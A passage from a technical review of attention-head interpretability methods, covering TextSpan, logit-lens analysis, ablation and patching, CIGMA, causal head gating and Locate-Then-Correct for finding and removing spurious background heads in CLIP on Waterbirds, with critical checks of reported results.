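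The pool had 3,498 sentences. The researchers asked ChatGPT for general descriptions of images, then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. Some of the heads they found in ViT-L have an obvious theme (the paper counts layers and heads from 0, so layer 23 is the last):

| Head | Theme | Two of its first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color"; "Sepia-toned photograph" |
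| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects"; "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographic location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert"; "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 22, head 2 | Type of place | "Urban subway station"; "Tranquil boating on a lake" |

Other heads deal with shapes, animals or letters. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) lists later work that extends this kind of analysis beyond CLIP and also finds heads in late layers that read letters.

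To check that the descriptions capture what the heads do, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's contribution with the part that 60 descriptions could express, and everything outside the last four attention layers with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 60 descriptions nearly fill the space a head can write in. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rank of a ViT-L head's merged matrix as 64, which means that the head can write in at most 64 independent directions. The comparison with other word sets is better evidence, since the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than random vectors or common English words at every set size from 10 to 60.

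Many heads have no clear theme. For example, the first five descriptions for layer 21, head 4 mention dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, measured how common this is. They took five TextSpan descriptions per head in the last four layers of six CLIP models, had ChatGPT name a common theme, and asked three other language models whether each description fitted it. All three agreed that all five descriptions fitted for only 17 to 33% of heads, depending on the CLIP model.

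### Removing location heads on Waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues used TextSpan to make CLIP more robust on Waterbirds without any training. They read the descriptions of each head, labelled its role by hand, and removed the direct contributions of all heads whose theme was a geographic or scene location. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

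| Accuracy in %, before → after | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Worst group | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Worst group, best random removal | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
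| Overall | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

In all three models, accuracy rose in every group where the background is misleading. It fell in four of the six cases where the background matches the bird, by up to 7.5 points. This is the same pattern as in the three-head example, and good evidence that these heads carried background information into the decision.

The headline gain of 25 points in worst-group accuracy is for ViT-L alone, where the best of five random removals also gained 10 points. Choosing heads by their descriptions beat this control by about 15 points in ViT-L, 6 in ViT-H and 5 in ViT-B. Using the best of five trials makes the control strict, but its gain also shows that a rise in worst-group accuracy after removing some heads doesn't prove they were the right ones.

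ViT-H has a different problem, a general bias toward one class, which removing location heads can't correct. Its accuracy on waterbirds, averaged over the two backgrounds, was 53.5% before the removal and 52.8% after. The gap between the backgrounds shrank from 33 to 19 points, so the model relied less on the background, but it still classified almost half of all waterbirds as landbirds.

The overall accuracies reported for ViT-B seem to contain an error. Weighting the group accuracies by the number of test images in each group reproduces the overall accuracy of ViT-L and ViT-H to within about 0.1 points. For ViT-B, it gives 71.7% before and 77.0% after, below the reported 76.7% and 83.8%.

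The paper is also inconsistent about how it removed the heads. The main text describes replacing their contributions with averages, while an appendix caption describes setting them to zero. Gentile and colleagues repeated the experiment with zeros on an OpenCLIP model and raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 68.0%. A second team has therefore reproduced the effect, though it was about five points smaller than in the original.

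The same team then tried removing parts of heads instead of whole heads. Their method, SITH, splits each head's merged matrix into up to 64 pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes. It describes each written direction with a few words from a large vocabulary, and a language model judges which descriptions concern the background. Setting only those directions to zero gave 70.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with an average of 45.1% when the same number of directions were removed at random. SITH scored 2.6 points higher than the team's own rerun of TextSpan but lower than the 72.9% reported in the original TextSpan paper, so it is unclear whether removing parts of heads improves robustness more than removing whole heads. Locate-Then-Correct, a later method for separating heads that carry the background from heads that carry the bird, also uses TextSpan as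 a baseline.

### The logit lens and Head Pursuit

Language models allow a similar analysis without CLIP's text network. A language model computes a score (a logit) for every possible next token by multiplying its final state by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this matrix to a state from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. Applying the matrix to a single head's output shows which tokens the head directly makes more or less likely.

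With two classes, an auditor can subtract one class's row from the other's and multiply each head's output by the difference, which plays the role that u does in CLIP. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) did this for a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injections, inputs written to manipulate a language model. They weighted the result by how much each head and layer contributed to the residual stream. Among harmless inputs that the classifier labelled correctly, the same last-layer head had the strongest average push towards both "injection" and "benign", depending on the input. Ablating the six highest-scoring heads lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, by at most 0.015. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network compensate.

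*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) combines the logit lens with TextSpan's way of choosing descriptions. The method looks for a small set of rows of the unembedding matrix that can reconstruct a head's outputs over many inputs. At each step, it selects the row with the largest total overlap with the part of the outputs not yet reconstructed, then recalculates the weights of all rows selected so far. The logit lens corresponds to a single step of this procedure on a single input. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on Head Pursuit, relates the procedure to TextSpan.

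An auditor can also start from a concept and use the method to find heads related to it. To find colour heads, Basile and colleagues keep only the rows for colour words and rank the heads by how much of each head's variation these rows explain. They tested this on Mistral-7B, a language model, by reversing the sign of the outputs of the top heads for country names. Reversing eight heads, under 1% of the total, noticeably lowered performance on trivia questions with a country as the answer, while performance on the other questions fell more slowly. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens lowered performance equally on both kinds of question, and reversing random heads had little effect.

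They found similar specialisation in LLaVA-NeXT, which combines an image network with a language model. Reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from its image captions, while a standard score for caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. Reversing a head is a stronger change than removing it. If a head adds 1.2 to a score, removing it lowers the total by 1.2, but reversing it lowers the total by 2.4. A reversed head also passes reversed information on to later layers. These experiments show that the chosen heads affect the concept, but overstate what a model would lose without those heads.

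### Finding heads for any concept

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (*From Concepts to Components*, 2025) replaced the list of words with a single vector for the concept. For a class in an image classifier, this vector is the class's row in the final matrix. For a concept without such a row, an auditor can average the model's internal states on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. The method then computes the cosine similarity between the vector and each head's output, averages it over examples of the concept, and keeps the heads with the highest averages. The researchers call this set a module.

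Su, Kempe and Ullrich selected three heads for each class in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using 200 training images per class. Scaling these heads down or reversing them reduced accuracy on the class to around zero, while average accuracy across all classes fell much less. The heads were mostly in the last layers. Su, Kempe and Ullrich didn't audit Waterbirds, but the same method could find the heads that write a vector for "water background", computed from pictures of water and land without birds.

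Cosine similarity doesn't account for the length of a head's output, which affects the decision. A head with an output of length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.09 along the concept vector, while a head with length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 adds 1.5. The first head ranks higher by cosine even though the second has more than 16 times the effect. An auditor should therefore also compute the dot product of each head's output with the unit-length concept vector, which measures how much the head adds along it.

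### Limits of the decomposition

These shares measure only direct effects. Suppose a head in layer 5 copies information about the lake into the patches that show the bird, and a head in layer 22 reads it from there. The decomposition attributes the effect to the later head and the bird patches, and none of it to the earlier head. In the Waterbirds experiment, later layers could still use the removed heads' outputs. Switching a head off completely is a different test, in which later components may make up for the missing head. Researchers call this self-repair.

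Bouger and colleagues point out a related problem with projecting early heads onto the final class direction. Early layers represent information differently from the last one, so the projection can miss decisive information a head adds if only later layers turn it into evidence for a class. A variant called the tuned lens accounts for this by learning a separate translation for each layer.

TextSpan can only choose from the sentences it is given. If none fits a head, it still returns the one with the highest variance, which may make the head appear to have a different role or none. Gentile and colleagues object that the choice of images matters too, because a feature that hardly varies in the images can't account for much variation. TextSpan also ranks directions by how much they vary across general photographs, whether or not they affect the choice between the task's classes. A head described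 as a colour head could distinguish blue water from green forest, and an auditor who removes only location heads would miss it. This may be one reason why, after the repair, ViT-L still did 22 points worse on landbirds over water than on landbirds over land.

Someone also has to decide which themes are irrelevant to the task, and Madasu and colleagues show how much this choice matters. In OpenAI's ViT-B, they switched off heads whose consistent theme was location, then tested the model on Country-211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken. Accuracy fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. A location head with the same description is a target head on Country-211 but a spurious head on Waterbirds if it carries the background into the decision.

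## Testing a head by changing it

A head's direct share of the decision leaves out what later layers do with its output. To measure the full effect, an auditor changes the head's output, runs the remaining layers with the changed value, and compares the new prediction with the original. The measured effect depends on which value the auditor substitutes.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

| Method | What replaces the head's output | What the auditor learns |
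|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | How the prediction changes if the head adds nothing |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many inputs | How much the prediction depends on the way the output varies between inputs |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on a randomly chosen other input | How the prediction changes if the head supplies information about the wrong input |

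*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, writes a head's output on input x as h(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a reference dataset and δ(x) is the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resample ablation keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with the deviation on another input.

Suppose a head adds 5 to the "waterbird" score of every image, and the rest of the model has learned to subtract 5. Zeroing the head lowers every score by 5, so the model classifies almost every bird as a landbird, even though the head carried no information about any image. Mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average, leaves the predictions unchanged. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses mean ablation for this reason. Replacing the outputs of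 the first-layer heads with their averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these outputs don't depend much on the input, but although the increase is tiny in absolute terms, the error may have doubled.

Zero can also be a value that later layers never received during training. If a head's output along some direction always lies between 4 and 6, nothing in training determined how the next MLP handles a 0. Accuracy may then drop partly because later layers malfunction on an unfamiliar input, even if the head is irrelevant to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports one practical consequence, that a model reduced using zero ablation had to keep more of the original components to perform well. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*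 (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual states and delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs.

A head's average output isn't always a normal value for it either. The background head in the earlier three-head example adds −1.5 over land and +1.5 over water, so mean ablation on balanced data would replace its output with 0, which it may never produce for a real photograph. The average also depends on the dataset. In the Waterbirds training set, 74% of the images have a land background, so this head's average there is −0.72. Mean ablation with that value would push every test image towards "landbird", and a waterbird that scores 1.1 without the head would score only 0.38. Computing the average on balanced backgrounds is safer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes the average separately for each token position,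 and also tests constants found by optimisation.

For heads with a large effect, the choice between zero and mean ablation may matter little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Ablating five random heads reduced performance by about 6%.

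Small effects are harder to interpret. In Bahador's spectrogram study, zeroing an early head raised the error by 0.11% on average, but losing just the constant part of the head's output could cause an increase of that size. Mean ablation doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, it often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, so the researchers used zero ablation. They treat a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head when nothing replaces it.

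Ablating a head can also change which tokens later heads attend to, since their queries and keys depend on its output. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to prevent this. The researchers run the model normally and record all attention weights, then run it again without the head but with the recorded weights. Later heads still attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, and only the content they copy changes. In that study, the results were similar to those of ordinary ablation.

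### Swapping a head's output between matched images

Resample ablation with a random photograph changes the bird, its pose and the background at the same time. To isolate the effect of the background, an auditor needs two images that differ only in the background, such as the pairs that Ghosal and colleagues made by placing the same bird on water and on land. The auditor can then use activation patching, which copies an internal value from the model's run on one image into its run on the other.

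The auditor first runs the model on the bird over water and stores the head's output at every token. In a second run, on the same bird over land, the stored output replaces the head's own, and the later layers compute everything else as usual. If s is the model's "waterbird" score, the effect of the swap is

restoration = (s_patched − s_land) / (s_water − s_land)

A value of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the whole background. In the three-head example, swapping the background head's output raises the bird's score over land from −0.4 to 2.6, a restoration of 1. Swapping the output of a head that reads only the bird has no effect, because its output is the same in both images. In a real model, earlier layers may have mixed some of the background into the bird's patches, so even that head may score slightly above 0.

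Researchers have used matched inputs to test heads in models that answer questions about images. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) used scenes with two objects and swapped head outputs between matched inputs, only at the last token of the prompt. In one condition, the target object had the same features in both inputs but a different position, so any head whose swapped output changed the answer had to carry information about position. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the heads that two models, LLaVA and InternVL, use to locate objects with those they use to classify them. Nearly all heads had effects close to zero, and the top ten heads for the two tasks had only two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. These experiments concern the objects themselves, but the same design works for a spurious background.

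Patching can also follow a feature through several layers, for example when a head in layer 5 passes information about the lake to a head in layer 22. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses path patching for cases like this in a language model. In the lake example, the method would ablate the layer 5 head, save the layer 22 head's resulting output, and insert only that output into a normal run. The change in the prediction shows how much the layer 5 head contributes through the layer 22 head alone.

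### Similar attention, different effects

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* compares attention, ablation and patching in TabPFN-2.5, a model that predicts a missing value in a data table from other rows with known values. The model has 18 layers, each with three heads that attend across the columns. In the simpler of two tasks, each row holds three random numbers a, b and c, and the target is a·b + c.

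In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 (counting from 0) had almost equally concentrated attention, with an entropy of about 0.22 on a scale where 1 means evenly spread. Ablating head 2 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times that of any other head in any layer. Ablating head 0 had almost no effect, although an auditor who flagged heads for concentrated attention would have flagged both.

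Earlier work on language found similar mismatches. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues in which heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important when ablated. Heads with lower weights on rare words were essential for unusual inputs.

Patching TabPFN gave different results from ablation. The researchers corrupted the inputs and copied head outputs from a clean run into the corrupted one. The largest effects of the three heads were nearly equal, at 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations. For head 2, patching had its largest effect in layer 6, whereas ablation had done the most damage in layer 0. A head can be necessary at one layer and best able to restore the answer at another, so an auditor should report whether a test measured necessity or the ability to restore the answer.

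On the second task, with 50 input numbers, some clean outputs made the corrupted prediction worse. The most negative restoration was −25.5%, for head 1 in layer 17. The researchers suggest that the two runs had diverged so much by that layer that a clean output disrupted the corrupted computation. A negative restoration therefore doesn't show that a head is harmful. Two synthetic tasks are too few to establish how common such disagreements are, but the study shows that concentrated attention is not enough to make a head important.

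### Estimating a head's effect without ablating it

Ablating every head of a 144-head model separately takes 144 extra runs per input. The influence score of Bouger and colleagues needs no ablation runs. For head h in layer k, it is

S = Δ × C × α

where Δ is the head's direct push towards one class, C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share of what all attention layers add to the residual stream.

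The shares are based on proximity. The proximity of a part z to a total r is ‖r‖₁ − ‖z − r‖₁, or 0 if that is negative, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose three heads output (2, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (3, 1). Their proximities are 2, 3 and 0, so their shares are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The third head gets an influence score of zero because its output partly cancels theirs, even though removing it would change the layer's output from (3, 1) to (4, 1). The measure could miss a background head in the same way if the other heads in its layer outweigh it.

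The researchers checked the score on their prompt-injection classifier with 30,000 prompts, of which about 20,000 were harmless. They picked the six top heads on correctly detected attacks and ablated them, then did the same with the six top heads on correctly accepted harmless prompts. For comparison, they also picked heads by Δ alone and by C alone:

| Heads picked on | Drop in F1, influence score | Drop in F1, Δ alone | Drop in F1, C alone |
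|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Accepted harmless prompts | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

The full score found more important heads than the simple projection in only one of the two groups. Ablating the six heads it picked on harmless prompts caused 138 more missed attacks but only nine more false alarms, so these heads contributed little to recognising harmless prompts. The comparison also lacks a control with random heads. The score may help an auditor choose which heads to ablate first, but the auditor still has to ablate them to measure their effect.

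### CIGMA: removing the object and the context

*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, CVPR 2026) combines ablation with edits to the image. It compares the model's predicted probabilities for all classes before and after each edit.

CIGMA first looks for the part of each image that the model relies on. It optimises a 32 by 32 mask for 250 steps so that the model's prediction stays almost the same when the image's mean colour replaces everything outside the mask. Penalties keep the mask small and smooth. CIGMA treats the 35% of pixels with the highest mask values as the object and the rest as the context. It then makes one copy of the image without the object and one without the context, again filling the gaps with the mean colour.

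To compare two predicted distributions p and q, CIGMA uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2

where the sums run over the classes. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose a model gives a waterbird probabilities of 0.9 for "waterbird" and 0.1 for "landbird". Without the object they are 0.3 and 0.7, and without the context 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence from the original prediction is 0.205 in the first case and 0.063 in the second. The context's share of the total, 0.063/(0.205 + 0.063) = 0.24, is the background influence ratio, CIGMA's measure of background reliance.

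To score a head, CIGMA zeroes it and measures how much the context divergence falls, averaged over a sample of images that the model classified correctly. For a model with 144 heads, the procedure takes 541 runs per image, including the search for the mask. CIGMA then removes the 16 heads with the highest scores.

The abstract describes the ranking as a comparison of object and context reliance, but the formula for a head's score contains only the context term. Suppose that after head A is removed, the model gives the waterbird a probability of 0.85 with the context and 0.8 without it. The context divergence falls from 0.063 to 0.002, as it should for a background head. If removing head B instead gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.001. Head B therefore scores slightly higher than head A, although the model can barely recognise the bird without head B. An auditor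 would also need to check that the object divergence stays high after the ablation.

Another difficulty is that the mask marks what the model uses, which may not be the bird. If a model recognises waterbirds by the lake, the mask can count the lake as part of the object. CIGMA also scores heads only on correctly classified images, so it leaves out the images of waterbirds on land that the model gets wrong, where a misleading background does the most harm.

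*CIGMA* reports that accuracy rose by 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points and background reliance fell by 79.5 to 88.1% across three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet) and three vision-language models. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy in one of these models, InternVL2-26B, rose from 68.9% to 86.2%, while a pruning method called MDP reached 71.1%. The Waterbirds results do not include a control that removes 16 random heads, which mattered in the experiments of Gandelsman and colleagues.

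Other results in the same paper are difficult to reconcile with these gains. Maliha and Hougen also removed the 16 heads in three separate groups, and average accuracy fell each time, by 0.3 points for the four early heads, 0.8 for the eight middle ones and 0.2 for the four late ones. Removing all 16 together reportedly raised accuracy by at least 7.6 points. The falls in the background influence ratio for the three groups add up to 0.068. Removing all 16 reportedly cut the ratio by at least 79.5%, to an average of about 0.07, which implies a fall of at least 0.27. If some heads duplicate each other, removing them together could lower the ratio by more than the sum of the separate effects, but this doesn't explain why accuracy fell for every group and rose for the whole set.

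In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) masked groups of related patches to see what CLIP's predictions depend on, and found that many errors that people attribute to backgrounds have other causes. Their models and datasets differ from CIGMA's, but a gain of over 20 points from removing background heads would require a large share of the errors to come from backgrounds. The CIGMA results therefore need an independent replication, with removal of random heads as a control.

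### Causal head gating

Ablating heads one at a time can miss effects that depend on several heads together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead learn a gate between 0 and 1 for every head at the same time. The gate multiplies the head's output, so 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. The model's own weights stay fixed, and an optimiser chooses the gates G to minimise

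L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first sum runs over the training examples and is small when the gated model gives the correct text y a high probability. The second sum runs over the heads and uses σ⁻¹, a clipped inverse sigmoid that rises as a gate opens, so a positive λ rewards open gates and a negative λ rewards closed ones.

Without the second term, a gate near 1 would be ambiguous, because the task might need the head or the head might make no difference. The researchers first fit the gates with λ = 0. Starting from that result, they fit them once with a positive λ, which gives G⁺, and once with a negative λ, which gives G⁻:

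| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on maths, syntax and commonsense questions, using ten random seeds for each model and task. To check the roles, they switched heads on and off in the model with the G⁺ gates applied. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, removing irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it. This confirms the roles among the heads that G⁺ keeps, but doesn't show that a head would have the same role in the unmodified model.

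The second check used activation patching with matched prompts. In one set of tasks, each prompt contained ten worked examples, such as words with their antonyms. The researchers shuffled the answers, then replaced individual heads' outputs with those from the unshuffled prompt to see which heads brought back the right answer. These heads also had significantly higher facilitation scores. The comparison used each head's highest score over at least ten fits, because a head could be facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in another.

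A head's role often changed from one seed to another. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering for at least one seed. Depending on the model and task, 14 to 59% of heads were interfering for at least one seed, but at most 1.3% were interfering for all ten. If two heads supply the same information, one fit may keep the first and close the second, while another fit does the opposite. A single fit is therefore weak evidence that a particular head is harmful.

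### Is an interfering head a spurious head?

An interfering head lowers performance on the data used to fit the gates. If the gates are fit on the training data, a spurious head can raise performance, because the feature it carries helps predict the labels in that data.

The bird scores 2.6 over water and −0.4 over land with the background head, and 1.1 over either without it. If a logistic function turns these scores into probabilities, the loss, −log P, is 0.07 over water and 0.91 over land with the head, and 0.29 over either without it. When 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, the average loss is 0.11 with the head and 0.29 without it, so the optimiser keeps the gate open and the head counts as facilitating. When only half the backgrounds match, the average loss is 0.49 with the head and still 0.29 without it, so the optimiser closes the gate and the same head counts as interfering.

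To find spurious heads with causal head gating, an auditor has to fit the gates on data where the spurious correlation is absent or reversed. Maliha and Hougen adapted the method to images to compare it with CIGMA, and fitted the gates to the ordinary classification objective. If the backgrounds in their training data helped predict the labels, that objective favored keeping the background heads.

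Madasu and colleagues found that the CLIP heads whose text descriptions consistently fit one concept mattered most for performance, and that these heads also learned spurious correlations that amplified social biases. Gates fitted for average performance would probably classify many of these heads as facilitating.

A head may also interfere without relying on a spurious feature. For example, a head that pushes every image towards "landbird" lowers the probability of the correct answer for every waterbird, whatever the background. *V-SEAM* (2025) looks for negative heads in models that answer questions about images. It masks each head on examples the model gets wrong and selects the heads whose removal raises the prediction probability most. On Waterbirds, this would probably find some background heads, because many errors occur where the background is misleading, but it could also find the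 head with the general bias. Swapping a head's output between two images of the same bird on different backgrounds would distinguish the two kinds of head, because the biased head's output would be the same in both images.

Nam and colleagues also used matched tasks in a variant of causal head gating. They fitted gates to preserve a model's performance on one version of a task and destroy it on another, for example with one version giving examples in the prompt and the other giving a written instruction. They then tested the gates on a task left out of the fitting, turning singular words into plurals. With gates fitted to preserve learning from examples, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples, and from 98% to 0% when it gave an instruction. With gates fitted to preserve instruction following, accuracy with examples fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also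 fell, from 98% to 21%. An image version could preserve the recognition of birds on plain grey while destroying the recognition of empty lakes and forests, but the gates could not separate the two cleanly if the same heads carry information about both.

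## Telling heads that carry the spurious feature from heads that carry the class

When a photograph shows a waterbird on water, heads that respond to the bird and heads that respond to the background all push CLIP towards "waterbird", so the size of a head's contribution doesn't show which feature it carries. When the waterbird is on land, the two kinds of head push in opposite directions. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025; listed at ICML 2026 as *Locate then Correct*) uses this difference to sort heads automatically. Its method, Locate-Then-Correct, compares images that CLIP gets wrong with images that it gets right, then ablates the heads behind the errors and amplifies the heads behind the correct predictions.

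### Comparing errors with correct predictions

The method uses only images whose background contradicts the label. In Waterbirds, these are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. For each image, it computes every head's direct share of the decision, then gives a 1 to the head with the largest share and a 0 to all the others. Averaging each head's scores over many images gives V, the fraction of images on which that head had the largest share.

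The method calculates V separately for the mismatched images that CLIP classifies wrongly and those it classifies correctly. Each head then gets two scores:

spurious score = V_wrong − V_correct

target score = V_correct − V_wrong

A score counts only if it is above 1/K, where K is the number of heads that ranked first on at least one image in either set.

Suppose there are 100 errors and 100 correct predictions, and five heads rank first at least once, so the threshold is 0.2. On the errors, a background head ranks first 60 times, a bird head 10 times, a head that responds to photographic style 20 times, and two others 5 times each. On the correct predictions, the background head ranks first 10 times and the bird head 60 times, while the counts for the other three are the same. The background head's spurious score is 0.5, the bird head's target score is 0.5, and the other three heads score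 0.

The reasoning is that CLIP gets a mismatched image wrong when the background influences its prediction more than the bird does, so the head that contributed most to the wrong answer probably responds to the background. When CLIP gets such an image right, the bird had more influence. Heads that often rank first for some other reason do so in both sets, so the subtraction removes them.

The paper is inconsistent about which class the shares refer to when the prediction is wrong. Its formula for the comparison uses the true class. In the earlier three-head example, a waterbird over land gets +1.2 from the bird head and −1.5 from the background head, so the bird head has the largest share towards the true class even though CLIP predicts "landbird". The bird head would then rank first on both wrong and correct predictions, so subtracting would not single out any head. The method makes sense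 if it picks the head that contributes most to the predicted class, which is how the paper defines the score for two-class tasks a page earlier.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

Keeping only the top head makes the scores less noisy, but it hides other heads with similar effects. If two background heads add 1.5 and 1.4 to every wrong prediction, only the first gets a score. The method also misses indirect effects, as does the decomposition it builds on.

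A high spurious score doesn't prove that a head uses the background, either. Yeo and colleagues list 4,795 images in their validation set, 240 of them mismatched, but these are the counts for the Waterbirds training set, so they seem to have located the heads on the training images. Of the 240, 184 show landbirds on water. A head that pushes every image towards "waterbird" would support the errors on these 184 images and oppose the correct predictions, so it could get a high spurious score without using the background.

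A head can also come top in both sets. In ViT-B, the smallest of the three CLIP models in the study, the head that best represents the bird (layer 11, head 5, counting from 0) scored fairly high on errors as well as on correct predictions. The results were clearer in the two larger models, where a single head accounted for close to 60% of the top places. The method needed only a small part of the labelled images to find the right heads in ViT-L, but most of them in ViT-B.

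Yeo and colleagues also tried locating the heads on all images instead of only the mismatched ones. In 4,555 of the 4,795 images the background agrees with the label, so background heads support many correct predictions and can look like target heads. In ViT-B, the method therefore confused the two kinds of head and amplified the spurious ones. Accuracy on the worst group was 15%, compared with 73.3% when the method used only mismatched images. In ViT-H, the largest model, this accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 69.3%, and in ViT-L the method found the same heads with both sets of images.

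### Ablating spurious heads and amplifying target heads

The first correction is mean ablation of the spurious heads. Zero ablation worked equally well.

The second correction strengthens what the target heads contribute about the bird, a step the paper calls knowledge injection. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list true visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. CLIP's text network turns each pair of descriptions into two vectors, and their difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction u. For a target head with output z, the method computes

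z ← z + u (z·u)/(u·u)

This doubles the part of z that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. If z is (0.6, 0.8) and u is (1, 0), the new output is (1.2, 0.8). The method repeats the step for every direction, so two pairs of descriptions with nearly the same meaning make that part of the output almost four times as large.

In the three-head example, doubling the bird head's 1.2 raises the score over land from −0.4 to 0.8, which corrects the prediction even though the background head still contributes −1.5. Doubling also amplifies a head's errors, so if the bird head misclassifies a gull as a sparrow, the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

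The descriptions have to be about the bird. The paper's example pair is "water background" and "land background", but this is presumably a mistake, because amplifying that direction would strengthen the spurious feature.

### Results on Waterbirds

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. None of these methods trains CLIP or a new classifier.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
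| Zero-shot CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablation of spurious heads only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Amplification of target heads only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
| TextSpan | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| RoboShot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |

RoboShot, from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), works on CLIP's whole image vector. It uses a language model to label directions as harmful or helpful, then removes the harmful ones and amplifies the helpful ones. Ortho-Cali edits the text vectors instead.

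Amplifying the target heads accounts for most of the improvement. Amplification alone raises worst-group accuracy by 18 to 28 points, while ablating the spurious heads alone raises it by 7 to 13. After amplification, ablation adds 6 points in ViT-B but less than 2 in the other models. These smaller gains are less than the variation from rewording the descriptions. Across three sets of descriptions, the full method's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points in ViT-L and 5.5 in ViT-H. The average for ViT-H was 66.7%, so the 71.3% in the table is a better-than-average result.

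Strengthening heads that already carry the right feature helped more than the proposed repair of ablating spurious heads. This may be because the ablation method removes very few heads. In ViT-L, where ablation helped least, the method found only one spurious head, so any other heads that carry the background kept their influence.

However, amplification helps only when it is applied to the heads that carry the class. When the researchers applied RoboShot's amplification step alone to the whole image vector, worst-group accuracy was 45.6%, 45.2% and 42.8%, below zero-shot CLIP in two of the three models. The whole vector also contains the background heads' contributions. In the three-head example, doubling every head's contribution changes the total from −0.4 to −0.8, so the prediction stays wrong. Amplifying only the bird head increases its contribution relative to the background's.

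The random-head control supports the same conclusion, since ablating and amplifying random heads left every model worse than before. But it randomizes the heads for both corrections at once, so it doesn't show what ablating random heads alone would do. An auditor needs that comparison to judge the 7 to 13 points gained from ablation. In the experiments of Gandelsman and colleagues, the best of five random removals gained 10 points in ViT-L, more than the 7.3 points gained here by ablating the located head.

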